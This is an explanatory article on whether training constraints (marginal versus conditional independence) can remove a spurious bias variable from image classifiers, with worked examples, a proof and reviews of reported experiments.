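# Can constraints on a classifier remove a bias when the bias variable and the label stay linked at deployment?

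## What is a bias variable, and what can a constraint on a classifier change?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "dog". Engineers fit it to labelled examples and then apply it to unlabelled inputs. This can go wrong when the examples link the label to something that should not matter. If most dogs in a photo collection have light fur and most cats have dark fur, fur colour predicts the label in that collection, even though it does not determine whether an animal is a dog. A classifier fitted to the collection may rely on fur colour and mislabel black dogs. Researchers have proposed many debiasing methods since the mid-2010s, and a large family of them constrains training so that what the classifier computes carries no information about the unwanted variable, such as fur colour.

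In the cats-and-dogs example, the input X is a photograph and Y is its label. The signal S is the part of the photograph that bears on the label for the reason people care about, such as the shape of the muzzle and ears. The bias variable B is fur colour. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) likewise describes inputs as mixtures of a signal and a bias that is spuriously correlated with the label. A neural network first turns X into a list of numbers, the representation R, and its last layers turn R into the prediction f(X).

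The link between B and Y can have a trivial origin. In *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) imagine that photographing dark-furred dogs brings bad luck, so few such pictures exist. They add that people choose pictures because they show cats or dogs, and accept an uneven mix of fur colours if they must.

### Why unconstrained training picks up the bias variable

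Unconstrained training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the classifier to minimise its average error on the training examples. This objective does not distinguish S from B. Suppose a collection has equally many cats and dogs, where 80% of the dogs are light and 80% of the cats are dark, and the photographs are so poor that shape identifies the animal correctly only 75% of the time, whatever the fur. The rule "light means dog" is right in 80% of cases. Where fur and shape disagree, fur is right more often, so the classifier with the lowest average error on this collection follows the fur.

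A classifier can rely on a bias variable even when the images are clear. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, consider handwritten digits where each digit has its own colour in the training set. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the training data perfectly, and the network will probably use colour because it is simple to extract. This is usually called shortcut learning. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, define it as reliance on features that are easy to represent and that predict the label in training, but whose association with the label changes elsewhere.

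A biased classifier can have high average accuracy and still do badly on some groups. In CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity portraits, non-blond men outnumber blond men about fifty to one. Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, trained a network with no debiasing term to recognise blond hair. Its accuracy was 95.1% overall but 53.2% on the worst of the four groups defined by hair colour and gender.

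### Using the bias variable and depending on it

The word "bias" can refer to three separate facts here, which are often confused. The first is the dependence between B and Y, which comes from the world or from how somebody collected the pictures. The second is the classifier's use of B, meaning whether f(X) would change if only the fur in a photograph changed. The third is the dependence between f(X) and B in a particular population, such as whether the classifier outputs "dog" more often for light-furred animals than for dark-furred ones. A constraint in training can change the classifier's use of B and the dependence of its output on B, but not the dependence between B and Y.

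Two variables are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. For R and B this means P(R | B) = P(R), written R ⊥ B. They are conditionally independent given Y when B gives no further information about R once the label is known: P(R | B, Y) = P(R | Y), written R ⊥ B | Y. Debiasing methods build on one or the other:

- The **marginal constraint** requires R ⊥ B, or f(X) ⊥ B. For predictions, the fairness literature calls it demographic parity. The classifier must answer "dog" equally often for light-furred and dark-furred animals.
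- The **conditional constraint** requires R ⊥ B | Y, or f(X) ⊥ B | Y. For predictions its names are equalized odds and separation. The classifier must answer "dog" equally often for light and dark dogs, and equally often for light and dark cats.

Constraining R is stricter than constraining f(X), because nothing computed from R alone can reveal information that R lacks, whereas f(X) may leave out information that R still contains. Seo and colleagues froze the features of a CelebA hair-colour network and retrained only its last layer on resampled data, which raised accuracy on the worst group by 19 percentage points.

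The output of a classifier can depend on B even if the classifier ignores B. Take one that reads only shape in the collection above. It answers "dog" for 75% of dogs and 25% of cats, whatever their fur. But 80% of the light-furred animals are dogs, so it answers "dog" for 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of them, against 35% of the dark-furred ones. The gap of 30 points arises because fur and output both depend on the label. For any classifier with two labels that satisfies the conditional constraint,

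P(f(X) = dog | light) − P(f(X) = dog | dark) = (t − e) × [P(Y = dog | light) − P(Y = dog | dark)],

where t is the share of dogs it labels "dog" and e is the share of cats it labels "dog". The factor t − e measures how well the classifier tells the animals apart, and the bracket measures the link. Their product is zero only if the classifier is useless or the link is absent. A perfect classifier would show a gap of 60 points, so making a fur-blind classifier more accurate makes its output depend more on fur.

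Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, showed the same effect in a network whose workings they could inspect. The task was to tell a box from a cross in small noisy images. Seven pixel patterns occur in every box and in no cross, and the network had a single filter, which could detect only one of them. It made no errors on the test images. All seven patterns correlated almost perfectly with its output (r² of at least 0.978), including the six it did not detect. Once the researchers conditioned on the true label, only the pattern that matched the filter was still significantly correlated with the output.

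That test works when the label is the only link between the feature and the other features the network uses. If the light-furred dogs in a collection were mostly large breeds, the outputs of a classifier that uses size would vary with fur color even among dogs. Causal graphs, which are diagrams of which variables influence which, help to spot such cases.

Conversely, a classifier can use B and still have an output that is independent of it. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gives a toy example. B is 0 or 1 with equal chance, a hidden quantity varies around B, and the label and a second input, u, both come from noisy readings of that quantity. Unconstrained training produced a score of roughly 0.7u + 0.7B. Deleting B from the inputs would not have made the score independent of B, because u is correlated with B. Under the marginal constraint,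 the score became roughly 0.6u − 0.6B + 0.6. The distribution of u − B is the same for both values of B, so the output is now independent of B. This independence comes from subtracting B, so the constraint has not produced a classifier that ignores B.

### How a constraint becomes a penalty

Training cannot impose R ⊥ B directly. An independence test returns yes or no, which gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, and the network sees only a small batch of examples at a time. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective:

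total loss = task loss(f(X), Y) + λ · D(R, B).

D measures the dependence between R and B, and λ sets its weight. Ideally, D is zero only when R and B are independent. With λ at zero, training is unconstrained. A moderate λ gives a compromise in which some dependence usually remains. The conditional constraint requires a measure D(R, B | Y) instead.

One way to get D is to train an adversary, a second network that predicts B from R, while training the first network to make that prediction fail. Zhang and colleagues attach the adversary to the output f(X). If the adversary receives only f(X), it enforces the marginal constraint, and if it also receives Y, it enforces the conditional one. If f(X) depended on B, the best possible adversary would predict B better than one that uses only how common each value of B is, so if even the best adversary does no better, f(X) and B are independent. In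 practice, training may not find the best possible adversary, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their convergence proof rests on assumptions that most neural networks do not meet.

Mutual information measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about B: I(R; B) = H(B) − H(B | R), where H is entropy. It is zero exactly when R and B are independent. It is hard to compute for representations with many dimensions, so *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) uses a neural network to estimate it and alternates between improving the estimate and improving the representation. Seo and colleagues penalise the conditional version, I(R; B | Y).

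The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, needs no second network. It applies non-linear transformations to R and B and measures the covariance between the results. In a batch, the value is high when animals with similar fur also have similar representations. The common estimate is Tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)², where K and L are tables of pairwise similarities for R and for B, H is a matrix that centres them, and n is the batch size. If the family of transformations is rich enough, HSIC is zero only when R and B are independent. *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019) takes this theorem from earlier work by Gretton and colleagues.

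Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distribution of R among light-furred animals with its distribution among dark-furred ones. It is the largest difference between the two groups' averages for any function of R in a chosen class. *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems* (2020) defines HSIC as the MMD between the joint distribution of two variables and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. MMD penalties go back at least to *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) and remain in use, for instance in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026).

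A small penalty on the training data is weak evidence of independence. Makar and colleagues warn that a network can overfit the MMD term, which makes the training estimate understate the true discrepancy. They therefore discard models whose MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero. Conditional measures are even less reliable, according to Reimers and colleagues in their 2021 paper, because limited data affects them more.

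### A short history of adversarial debiasing

The adversarial methods grew out of domain adaptation, where researchers trained features that a second network, the adversary, could not use to identify which of two datasets an image came from. Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to fairness in 2018. Their training rule removes the part of each classifier update that would help the adversary, then adds a term that makes the adversary perform worse. On census data, with income as the label, they report equalized odds to within 1%.

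Kim and colleagues moved the adversary from the output to the representation and derived its loss from mutual information. They also stated an assumption that other papers often leave implicit, that B and Y share a great deal of information in training and almost none at test time. Their datasets fit this assumption. One training set contains bright dogs and dark cats, another contains dark dogs and bright cats, and the test set has no colour bias.

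*Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* (Adeli, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for continuous bias variables such as age. Scoring the adversary by squared error fails for these variables, because the representation can increase the error without limit by shifting every prediction by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The method instead scores the adversary by squared correlation, which stays between 0 and 1. The paper proves that if no function of the representation R correlates with the bias variable B, then the average of B is the same for every value of R. This is weaker than independence, because the spread of B may still vary with R.

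Adeli and colleagues also distinguished "dataset bias", which comes from skewed sampling, from "task bias", where B and Y are intrinsically connected. One of their tasks was to recognise HIV infection from brain scans, and HIV speeds up brain ageing. For task bias, they train the adversary within a single diagnostic class, which amounts to a conditional constraint. They call predicting Y accurately with full independence from B "an impossible task". This is true of perfect prediction, since a perfect f(X) equals Y and Y depends on B, but the toy example of Zhang and colleagues shows that a prediction can be useful and still be independent of B.

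The conditional constraint had been available since 2018, but Reimers and colleagues found in 2021 that most adversarial methods were still designed for marginal independence. They compared the two constraints on images of cats and dogs.

### What happens to the link after training

Whether a constraint helps depends on the link between B and Y once the classifier is in use. The table shows two rules applied to the collection above. In training, classifying by fur was right 80% of the time and classifying by shape was right 75% of the time. The share of cats with dark fur always equals the share of dogs with light fur.

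| The link at deployment | Dogs with light fur | Accuracy when following fur | Accuracy when following shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| vanishes | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| weakens | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| reverses | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| remains | 80% | 80% | 75% |

The link between the bias variable and the label disappears at deployment if it came only from how the data were collected. Reimers and colleagues give the example of a driver-assistance system that estimates the risk of aquaplaning. Driving on a flooded road is dangerous, so engineers photograph those conditions at a special facility. The background therefore predicts the label in training but not on the open road.

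Makar and colleagues are concerned that the link may weaken or reverse at deployment. They consider all deployments in which the share of each fur colour among dogs and among cats changes arbitrarily, while the proportion of dogs and the way each label appears in the signal stay fixed. A risk-invariant predictor is a classifier whose expected error is the same in all of these deployments. The shape rule is risk-invariant because it scores 75% in every row.

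A link that remains, in whole or in part, is a persistent link. Following fur can then still help, and in the last row it scores five points higher than following shape. A designer may still want to give up those points. Reimers and colleagues mention software that predicts absence from work. They write that it should ignore pregnancy, yet sex still influences absence after the software is in use, and they state that their model of bias does not cover that case.

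## Which constraint works when the link disappears at deployment?

If B and Y are linked only in the training data, the classifier loses accuracy as soon as it is deployed. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) measures this drop on four datasets. The AUC of networks with no debiasing term fell by 0.10 to 0.25 when the test set lacked the link. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

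Reimers and colleagues argued in 2021 that designers should use the conditional constraint when the link disappears at deployment, because the marginal one does harm. They supported this with a theorem and with experiments on synthetic images and on photographs of cats and dogs. Their evidence that the marginal constraint does harm is strong, but they have weaker evidence that the conditional constraint beats having no constraint.

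### The bias model

In this model, the signal S determines the label Y, and the input X is a mixture of S and the bias variable B. In the training data, S also influences B. The influence runs in that direction because people choose the pictures for the animals, not the fur. At deployment, S no longer influences B, and B is independent of both S and Y.

The aquaplaning system fits this model, with the standing water on the road as S and the location, which determines the background, as B. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same work, adds an example from medicine. Dermatologists sometimes draw a scale next to a skin lesion that they suspect is malignant, so the scale predicts the diagnosis in training. The preprint assumes that this link is absent in use, but if dermatologists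 take the pictures for the classifier and keep drawing scales, the link persists and the model no longer fits.

### The theorem in the linear case

According to Theorem 1, the optimal classifier under this model satisfies the conditional constraint and violates the marginal one. The published proof covers the case where all relations are linear and Y is a single number. Dependence then appears as covariance, so the proof only requires computing two covariances.

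1. Split B into a part that S determines and a part B* that is independent of S: B = α₁S + α₂B*.
2. The label depends on the signal alone: Y = ζ₁S.
3. The model assumes that X contains enough information to recover S. The optimal classifier recovers it and computes the label, so f*(X) = ζ₁S.
4. The covariance of the classifier with B is Cov(f*(X), B) = Cov(ζ₁S, α₁S + α₂B*) = ζ₁α₁Var(S), because S and B* are uncorrelated.
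5. For the partial covariance given Y, subtract from f*(X) and from B whatever a linear regression on Y predicts, and take the covariance of the remainders:

Cov(f*(X), B | Y) = Cov(f*(X), B) − Cov(f*(X), Y) · Cov(B, Y) / Var(Y)

= ζ₁α₁Var(S) − ζ₁²Var(S) · ζ₁α₁Var(S) / (ζ₁²Var(S)) = 0.

The covariance in step 4 is zero only if every input has the same signal, the training data contain no link (α₁ = 0), or the label does not depend on the signal (ζ₁ = 0). Outside these cases, the best possible classifier has a nonzero marginal penalty but no conditional penalty.

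### Why the marginal penalty works against the signal

A marginal penalty rewards the classifier for making ζ₁α₁Var(S) smaller. Because α₁ and Var(S) are properties of the data, training can do this only by reducing ζ₁, which here is how strongly the output follows the signal. Reimers and colleagues conclude that marginal penalties will reduce accuracy.

The classifier has another way to lower the penalty, which is to subtract B. Suppose f(X) = aS + cB, where S and B* each have variance 1, α₁ = 0.8 and α₂ = 0.6, so that B has variance 1 too. Then

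Cov(f(X), B) = 0.8a + c, and Cov(f(X), B | Y) = 0.36c.

The classifier S − 0.8B has no marginal covariance with B in training, but its correlation with the signal is only 0.6 there and 0.78 at deployment, where B is noise. A classifier that outputs S has a correlation of 1 with the signal in both places, but its marginal covariance with B in training is 0.8. In the toy example of Zhang and colleagues, the marginal constraint also produced a negative weight on the bias variable, −0.6.

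The conditional covariance is zero only if c = 0, whatever the value of a, so a conditional penalty removes B and leaves the signal alone. The factor 0.36 is the variance B still has once the label is known. If B had no such variance, the conditional penalty would be zero for every classifier and have no effect.

### Crosses and squares

The synthetic experiment uses 8×8-pixel images that show a cross or a square in green or violet. In the 600 training images, every cross is green and every square is violet. In the test images, shape and colour are independent. On the shape task (Setup I in the paper), the label Y is the shape and the bias variable B is the mean colour. On the colour task (Setup II), Y is the colour and B is the difference between the pixel values in the square's position and those in the cross's position. Running both tasks controls for any preference small networks may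 have for colour or shape.

Reimers and colleagues tried three conditional penalties. Two are conditional versions of mutual information and HSIC. The third uses the maximum correlation coefficient (MCC), the highest correlation between any function of R and any function of B, after removing the influence of the label. They also reimplemented four earlier methods, including two adversaries from Zhang and colleagues, one of which receives the label. The table gives the mean accuracy on test images over 100 random initialisations.

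| Method | Shape task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.819 | 0.791 |
| Adeli and colleagues | 0.747 | 0.776 |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Adversary without the label | 0.736 | 0.837 |
| Adversary with the label | 0.747 | 0.750 |
| Conditional mutual information | 0.840 | 0.871 |
| Conditional HSIC | 0.846 | 0.868 |
| Conditional MCC | 0.854 | 0.867 |

On the shape task, all four earlier methods scored lower than the unconstrained network. The worst of the three new penalties scored 6.9 points higher than the best earlier method (the preprint misprints this gap as 5.9). On the colour task, one earlier method beat the unconstrained network but scored 3 points below the new penalties.

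The gain over no debiasing varies more between tasks. On the colour task it is about 8 points, far larger than the standard errors. On the shape task it is 2.1 to 3.5 points, but each mean has a standard error of 1.3 to 2.1 points, so even after 100 runs it is not clear that the new penalties do better than no debiasing.

An ablation study compared each penalty with its marginal version:

| Measure of dependence | Shape task, marginal | Shape task, conditional | Colour task, marginal | Colour task, conditional |
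|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.583 | 0.840 | 0.833 | 0.871 |
| HSIC | 0.744 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.868 |
| MCC | 0.757 | 0.854 | 0.807 | 0.867 |

Conditioning the penalty on the label helped in all six comparisons, by at least 3.8 points. Much of the difference arises because the marginal penalty hurt performance. With mutual information on the shape task, the marginal version fell 23.6 points below the unconstrained network, close to chance, while the conditional version rose 2.1 points above it. This is what the covariance calculation predicts.

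The result for one of the two adversaries does not fit the paper's account. Reimers and colleagues class both adversaries as enforcing marginal independence, but Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2018 that an adversary that receives the label as well as the output enforces the conditional constraint. The adversary that received both scored below the unconstrained network on both tasks. Evidently, conditioning on the label is not enough by itself, and how a method measures dependence and how it trains must matter too.

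### Cats and dogs

The second experiment uses photographs labelled by species and fur colour. Reimers and colleagues set aside 20% of each combination as a test set and built eleven training sets from the rest. Across these sets, the share of dogs with dark fur rises from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, as does the share of cats with light fur. Each set has 2,469 images, because the rarest combination limits the size. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights, since the usual pretraining collection already contains thousands of dogs. The accuracies are means of three runs, and "best earlier method" is the highest score among the method of Adeli and colleagues and the two adversaries.

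| Dogs with dark fur in training | No debiasing | Best earlier method | Marginal HSIC | Conditional HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.627 | 0.617 | 0.611 | 0.615 |
| 10% | 0.800 | 0.785 | 0.759 | 0.801 |
| 20% | 0.845 | 0.829 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
| 30% | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.863 |
| 40% | 0.859 | 0.870 | 0.861 | 0.875 |
| 50% | 0.859 | 0.866 | 0.863 | 0.860 |
| 60% | 0.866 | 0.860 | 0.844 | 0.856 |
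| 70% | 0.844 | 0.854 | 0.835 | 0.859 |
| 80% | 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.820 | 0.836 |
| 90% | 0.773 | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.791 |
| 100% | 0.612 | 0.612 | 0.606 | 0.616 |

Conditional HSIC has the highest accuracy in seven of the eight partly biased sets, but its lead over no debiasing is at most 1.8 points. The methods already differ by 1.3 points in the balanced set, where there is no bias to remove, so I would not read much into leads of that size from three runs. The lead over marginal HSIC is larger, up to 4.2 points, and tends to grow with the bias. Reimers and colleagues report a correlation of 0.858 between this lead and the strength of the bias, but the printed accuracies match that figure only over the nine sets between 10% and 90%. Over all eleven sets, they give about 0.28, because the lead nearly disappears at both ends.

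At 0% and 100% every method scores between 0.59 and 0.63. Fur colour and species always match in these sets, so the label cannot be identified from the data. Because fur colour has only two values here, it does not vary within a species, so an exact conditional penalty would be zero for any classifier. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports a similar failure on other fully biased training sets, where existing debiasing methods often did worse than random guessing on test images that break the link.

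### A biased classifier can meet the conditional constraint

Theorem 1 has a shorter proof. A perfect classifier has f(X) = Y, so f(X) depends on B whenever Y does. Once Y is known, f(X) is fixed, so it is independent of B given Y. The proof does not assume linear relations or any particular causal structure.

Biased classifiers can also satisfy the conditional constraint, f(X) ⊥ B | Y. In the training set of crosses and squares, the rule "green means cross" uses only the bias variable, but it is always right and so satisfies the constraint exactly. On the test images it is right half the time. The constraint is therefore necessary for a perfect classifier but not sufficient for an unbiased one.

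The conditional constraint can expose reliance on B when the training data contain exceptions to the link between B and the label. If some cats have light fur, a classifier that relies on fur color labels those cats "dog" and the dark cats "cat", so its output depends on fur color among cats. With 10% exceptions, conditional HSIC beat marginal HSIC by 3.4 and 4.2 points. With no exceptions, it led by at most 1 point.

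This makes the results on crosses and squares puzzling, because that training set has no exceptions either, yet the conditional penalties still reached 0.84 to 0.87. Variation in hue may explain this. According to the preprint by Reimers and colleagues, each image has a hue of 0.3 or 0.9, with random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 added to every pixel. B is the mean colour after the noise is added, so some crosses are slightly greener than others. The new penalties act on the network's output scores, which can vary within a class even when the predicted class does not. If the score for "cross" rises with greenness, the penalty can detect it.

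That variation is very small. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the mean hue within a class has a standard deviation of about 0.007, while the two classes lie 0.6 apart. It is unclear whether so little variation can explain the gains. Repeating the shape task with constant hues would test this, since the gains should then disappear if the theory is right.

The preprint also reports how many of the trained classifiers met equalized odds according to three statistical tests. On the shape task, none of the 300 runs with the new penalties passed any of the tests, so the classifiers that improved did not satisfy the constraint that was supposed to explain the improvement. On the colour task, nearly all of the runs with the new penalties passed, but so did at least 99 of the 100 runs with no debiasing. A pass means only that the test found no significant dependence, but the networks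 with no debiasing appeared to satisfy the constraint already, even though they scored 8 points lower.

### The role of the validation set

Tuning is another possible explanation. Reimers and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of settings and compared them on an unbiased validation set, in which colour and shape are independent. Unlike the training set, this set shows which of the two is the label. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of settings influences whether a network uses colour or shape. The unconstrained network's score of 0.819 on the shape task also supports this explanation, since a network that used only colour would score 0.5.

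For the earlier methods, the researchers kept published settings where these existed and tuned the rest. On the shape task, the earlier methods ended up with learning rates 10 to 300 times those of the new penalties, and with penalty weights of 0.5 to 2, compared with 0.0625 for the new penalties. The learning rates are directly comparable, but the penalty weights are not, because they multiply different quantities. Any method could have matched the unconstrained network with a penalty weight of zero, but the researchers ruled this out by restricting the weights to the ranges in the original papers.

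*Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) argues that comparisons of debiasing methods need to cover several batch sizes, learning rates and architectures, because a single standard setting hides trends. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) cites evidence that unconstrained training can be surprisingly robust after enough tuning.

This objection does not apply to four pairs in the ablation study, because the marginal and conditional versions in each pair had identical settings. With mutual information, the conditional version scored 25.7 points higher on the shape task and 3.8 points higher on the colour task. On the colour task, it also scored 27.8 points higher with HSIC and 6.0 points higher with MCC. So tuning can hardly explain why the conditional penalty did better than the marginal one, although it may explain part of its advantage over no debiasing.

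The validation set is also a practical problem for designers, because data without the link may not exist before deployment. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) tested model selection on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds in which the background usually matches the bird. Models selected by ordinary validation accuracy were about as biased as unconstrained ones. If the validation data contain the link, relying on B raises validation accuracy, so selection favours the settings at which debiasing has the least effect.

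Blunk, Penzel and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Debiasing*, used the conditional criterion again under this harder condition. The task is to tell low handwritten digits from high ones in images where the digits are red or green. In the training images, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and the digit agrees with it 75% of the time. The validation set has the same link between colour and label, but the test set does not. They report that their penalty steered which features the network used. In these data, a classifier that follows colour makes errors, and its output depends on colour among images with the same label, so the conditional penalty can act on that dependence.

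### Large networks and small batches

Large networks often fit their training data perfectly by memorising any exceptions. A conditional penalty on the predictions then stops working. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* with MinDiff, a penalty that uses MMD to compare two groups' scores among positive cases only. On CelebA, they measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier missed blond hair. The penalty reduced the gap from 48.8 to 37.1 points in a small network, but only from 42.5 to 41.6 in their largest.

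In a large network, the training loss and the gap on the training images both reached zero after about 20,000 steps, which left the penalty nothing to reduce. The gap on test images remained. A marginal penalty stays active because even a perfect classifier violates demographic parity, but it keeps penalizing the classifier for using the signal.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that the problem is not limited to particular penalties. They consider linear classifiers with more input dimensions than training examples, and two training sets that differ in how strongly a spurious feature follows the label. For suitable parameters, any method that separates the training data with a positive margin will, with probability of at least 99%, produce a classifier whose error is 50% or more for some strength of the link between the spurious feature and the label. Some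 classifiers fit the data perfectly and ignore the spurious feature, but the data are not sufficient to find them.

Wald and colleagues also give a method that succeeds in the same setting. It fits one classifier to each of the two training sets using half of the data, then combines the classifiers under the constraint using the other half. The second step sets only two weights, so it cannot memorise the data. On Waterbirds, a version of this method reduced the gap in missed water birds by 20% on average, at every model size. The ordinary penalty stopped working once the model fitted its training data perfectly.

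Veldanda and colleagues instead kept the training loss from reaching zero, either by stopping training early or by "flooding", which reverses the updates whenever the loss falls below a set level. They compared errors after adjusting the decision thresholds to keep the gap within 10 points. For the largest CelebA network, the error was 6.1% with the penalty alone and 4.7% when either early stopping or flooding was added. Flooding helped much less on Waterbirds. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports that optimising fairness measures on a held-out set did not produce fair results on test data.

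The conditional penalty also needs more data per training step than the marginal one. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, point out that conditioning on Y splits the batch. A batch of 100 images with ten labels leaves about ten images per label, often too few for a reliable estimate. Their solution uses a fact that is already visible in the linear proof. To compute the partial covariance, it is enough to subtract from B what Y predicts:

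Cov(f(X), B | Y) = Cov(f(X), B − E[B | Y]).

The regression of B on Y does not involve the network, so a designer can fit it once, on separate data, before training. Training then only has to make R independent of the residual, B − E[B | Y], taken together with the label. Pogodin and colleagues measure this dependence with kernels, which also detect non-linear dependence, and prove that with rich enough kernels the measure is zero exactly when R ⊥ B | Y. In their experiments it outperformed earlier conditional measures, which need new regressions on every batch. The method still needs B to vary within a label. In the cats-and-dogs sets at 0% and 100%, B does not vary within a label, so the residual is zero for every photograph.

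## What does a constraint cost when the link remains at deployment?

If the link remains, a classifier that stops using the bias variable will usually make more errors. The increase depends on the constraint and on how well the signal identifies the label. A small example quantifies both effects.

### A worked example

Suppose the label Y is cat or dog with equal probability, and each photograph gives two binary features, shape (S) and fur (B). Shape matches the label with probability 0.8. Light fur counts as "dog", and fur matches the label with probability q = 0.9 in training and q′ at deployment. Given the label, S and B are independent, so animals with misleading fur are no more likely than others to have a misleading shape.

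The unconstrained rule predicts the label from fur, because fur is right and shape is wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the training photographs, while shape is right and fur is wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. Its accuracy at deployment is q′.

Under the conditional constraint, the best rule outputs "dog" for a dog-like shape and "cat" for a cat-like shape, whatever the fur colour. Let a be the probability that a rule outputs "dog" for a light-furred animal with a dog-like shape, and b the probability for a light-furred animal with a cat-like shape. The rule then outputs "dog" for 0.8a + 0.2b of the light-furred dogs and 0.2a + 0.8b of the light-furred cats. The constraint requires these two fractions to be the same for dark-furred dogs and cats. Because the two fractions determine a and b, these probabilities must also be the same for both fur colours, so the rule cannot use fur. The best rule that uses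 only shape scores 0.8, whatever q′ is.

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, prove a general version of this last point. Let E(b, y) be a classifier's expected error among cases with bias value b and label y. They assume that a change in the link alters how common each of these groups is, but not what the images within a group look like. The expected error at deployment is then

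Σ_y P(Y = y) · [P′(B = 0 | Y = y) · E(0, y) + P′(B = 1 | Y = y) · E(1, y)],

where P′ denotes the deployment probabilities. The conditional constraint makes E(0, y) equal to E(1, y). The two weights in the bracket add up to one, so they drop out and the error no longer depends on the link.

A rule that labels animals by shape violates the marginal constraint, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the light-furred animals in training have a dog-like shape, against 26% of the dark-furred ones. Any other rule that depends on shape but not fur also violates it, and a rule that uses neither can only guess. A rule can therefore beat chance under this constraint only if it uses fur.

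Finding the best such rule means choosing four probabilities, one for each combination of shape and fur, subject to one linear equation. This is a small linear program, similar to the one that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use to adjust a finished classifier. The symmetric solution is as follows:

- If shape and fur disagree, follow the shape.
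- If they agree, give the answer they both point to with probability 0.5/0.74 ≈ 0.676, and the opposite answer otherwise.

This rule answers "dog" for exactly half of the animals of each colour in training. Its accuracy at deployment is

0.8q′ × 0.676 + 0.2(1 − q′) × 0.324 + 0.8(1 − q′) ≈ 0.865 − 0.324q′.

The program has other solutions, which answer "dog" more or less often overall, but they have the same accuracy at every q′.

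| Rule | q′ = 0.9 | q′ = 0.8 | q′ = 0.5 | q′ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained (follows fur) | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Best under the conditional constraint (follows shape) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Best under the marginal constraint | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.703 | 0.832 |

The conditional constraint lowers accuracy by ten points if the link keeps its full strength, makes no difference at q′ = 0.8 and raises accuracy by 30 points if the link vanishes. Because every accuracy in the table is linear in q′, following the fur gives higher expected accuracy than the constraint only when the expected value of q′ exceeds 0.8. If the link will either stay at 0.9 or vanish, the probability that it stays must exceed 75%.

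The training data are identical in all four columns, so we cannot estimate that probability from them. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call this the "no fair lunch" problem. No model is best in every possible deployment, so any method for reducing bias relies on assumptions about where the bias comes from and which parts of it should be removed.

The marginal rule does worse than following the fur whenever q′ is above about 0.65. It beats following the shape only when q′ is below 0.2, where fur usually indicates the wrong animal and counting it as evidence against that animal helps. The rule's output is independent of fur only when the link is as strong as it was in training. At q′ = 0.5, it labels 34% of the light-furred animals and 66% of the dark-furred ones as dogs.

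### How the marginal constraint turns the bias variable against the signal

In the training photographs where shape and fur agree, they are right 0.72/0.74 = 97% of the time. The marginal rule misclassifies about a third of these easiest cases, because most light-furred animals are dogs and the rule may call only half of them dogs.

The rule also needs random choices. Of the sixteen rules that always give the same answer to the same combination of shape and fur, only four satisfy the marginal constraint. Two give the same answer to every photograph. Of the other two, one answers "dog" exactly when shape and fur agree, and the other exactly when they disagree. All four score 50%. A network with continuous scores can avoid random choices by using a higher threshold for light-furred animals than for dark-furred ones, but it still uses fur.

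A penalty may not achieve full independence, so accuracy under partial dependence also matters. Let the gap be the difference between the shares of light and dark animals that the rule classifies as "dog". The table below gives the best accuracy at q′ = 0.9 for a given gap, and accuracy is linear between rows.

| Gap | Best accuracy | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.900 | follows fur |
| 0.48 | 0.800 | follows shape |
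| 0 | 0.573 | leans against fur |

Reducing the gap from 1 to 0.48 removes the use of fur and lowers accuracy by ten points. Reducing it from 0.48 to 0 lowers accuracy by another 23 points and makes the classifier use fur again, with the opposite sign. Training that maximises accuracy minus λ times the gap produces the fur rule for λ below 0.19, the shape rule for λ between 0.19 and 0.47, and the fully constrained rule above that. A moderate marginal penalty can thus give the same classifier as the conditional constraint, which may be one reason why marginal methods sometimes do well in experiments. The gap alone does not show where to stop, but the dependence between output and fur among animals with the same label does, because it reaches zero at the shape rule.

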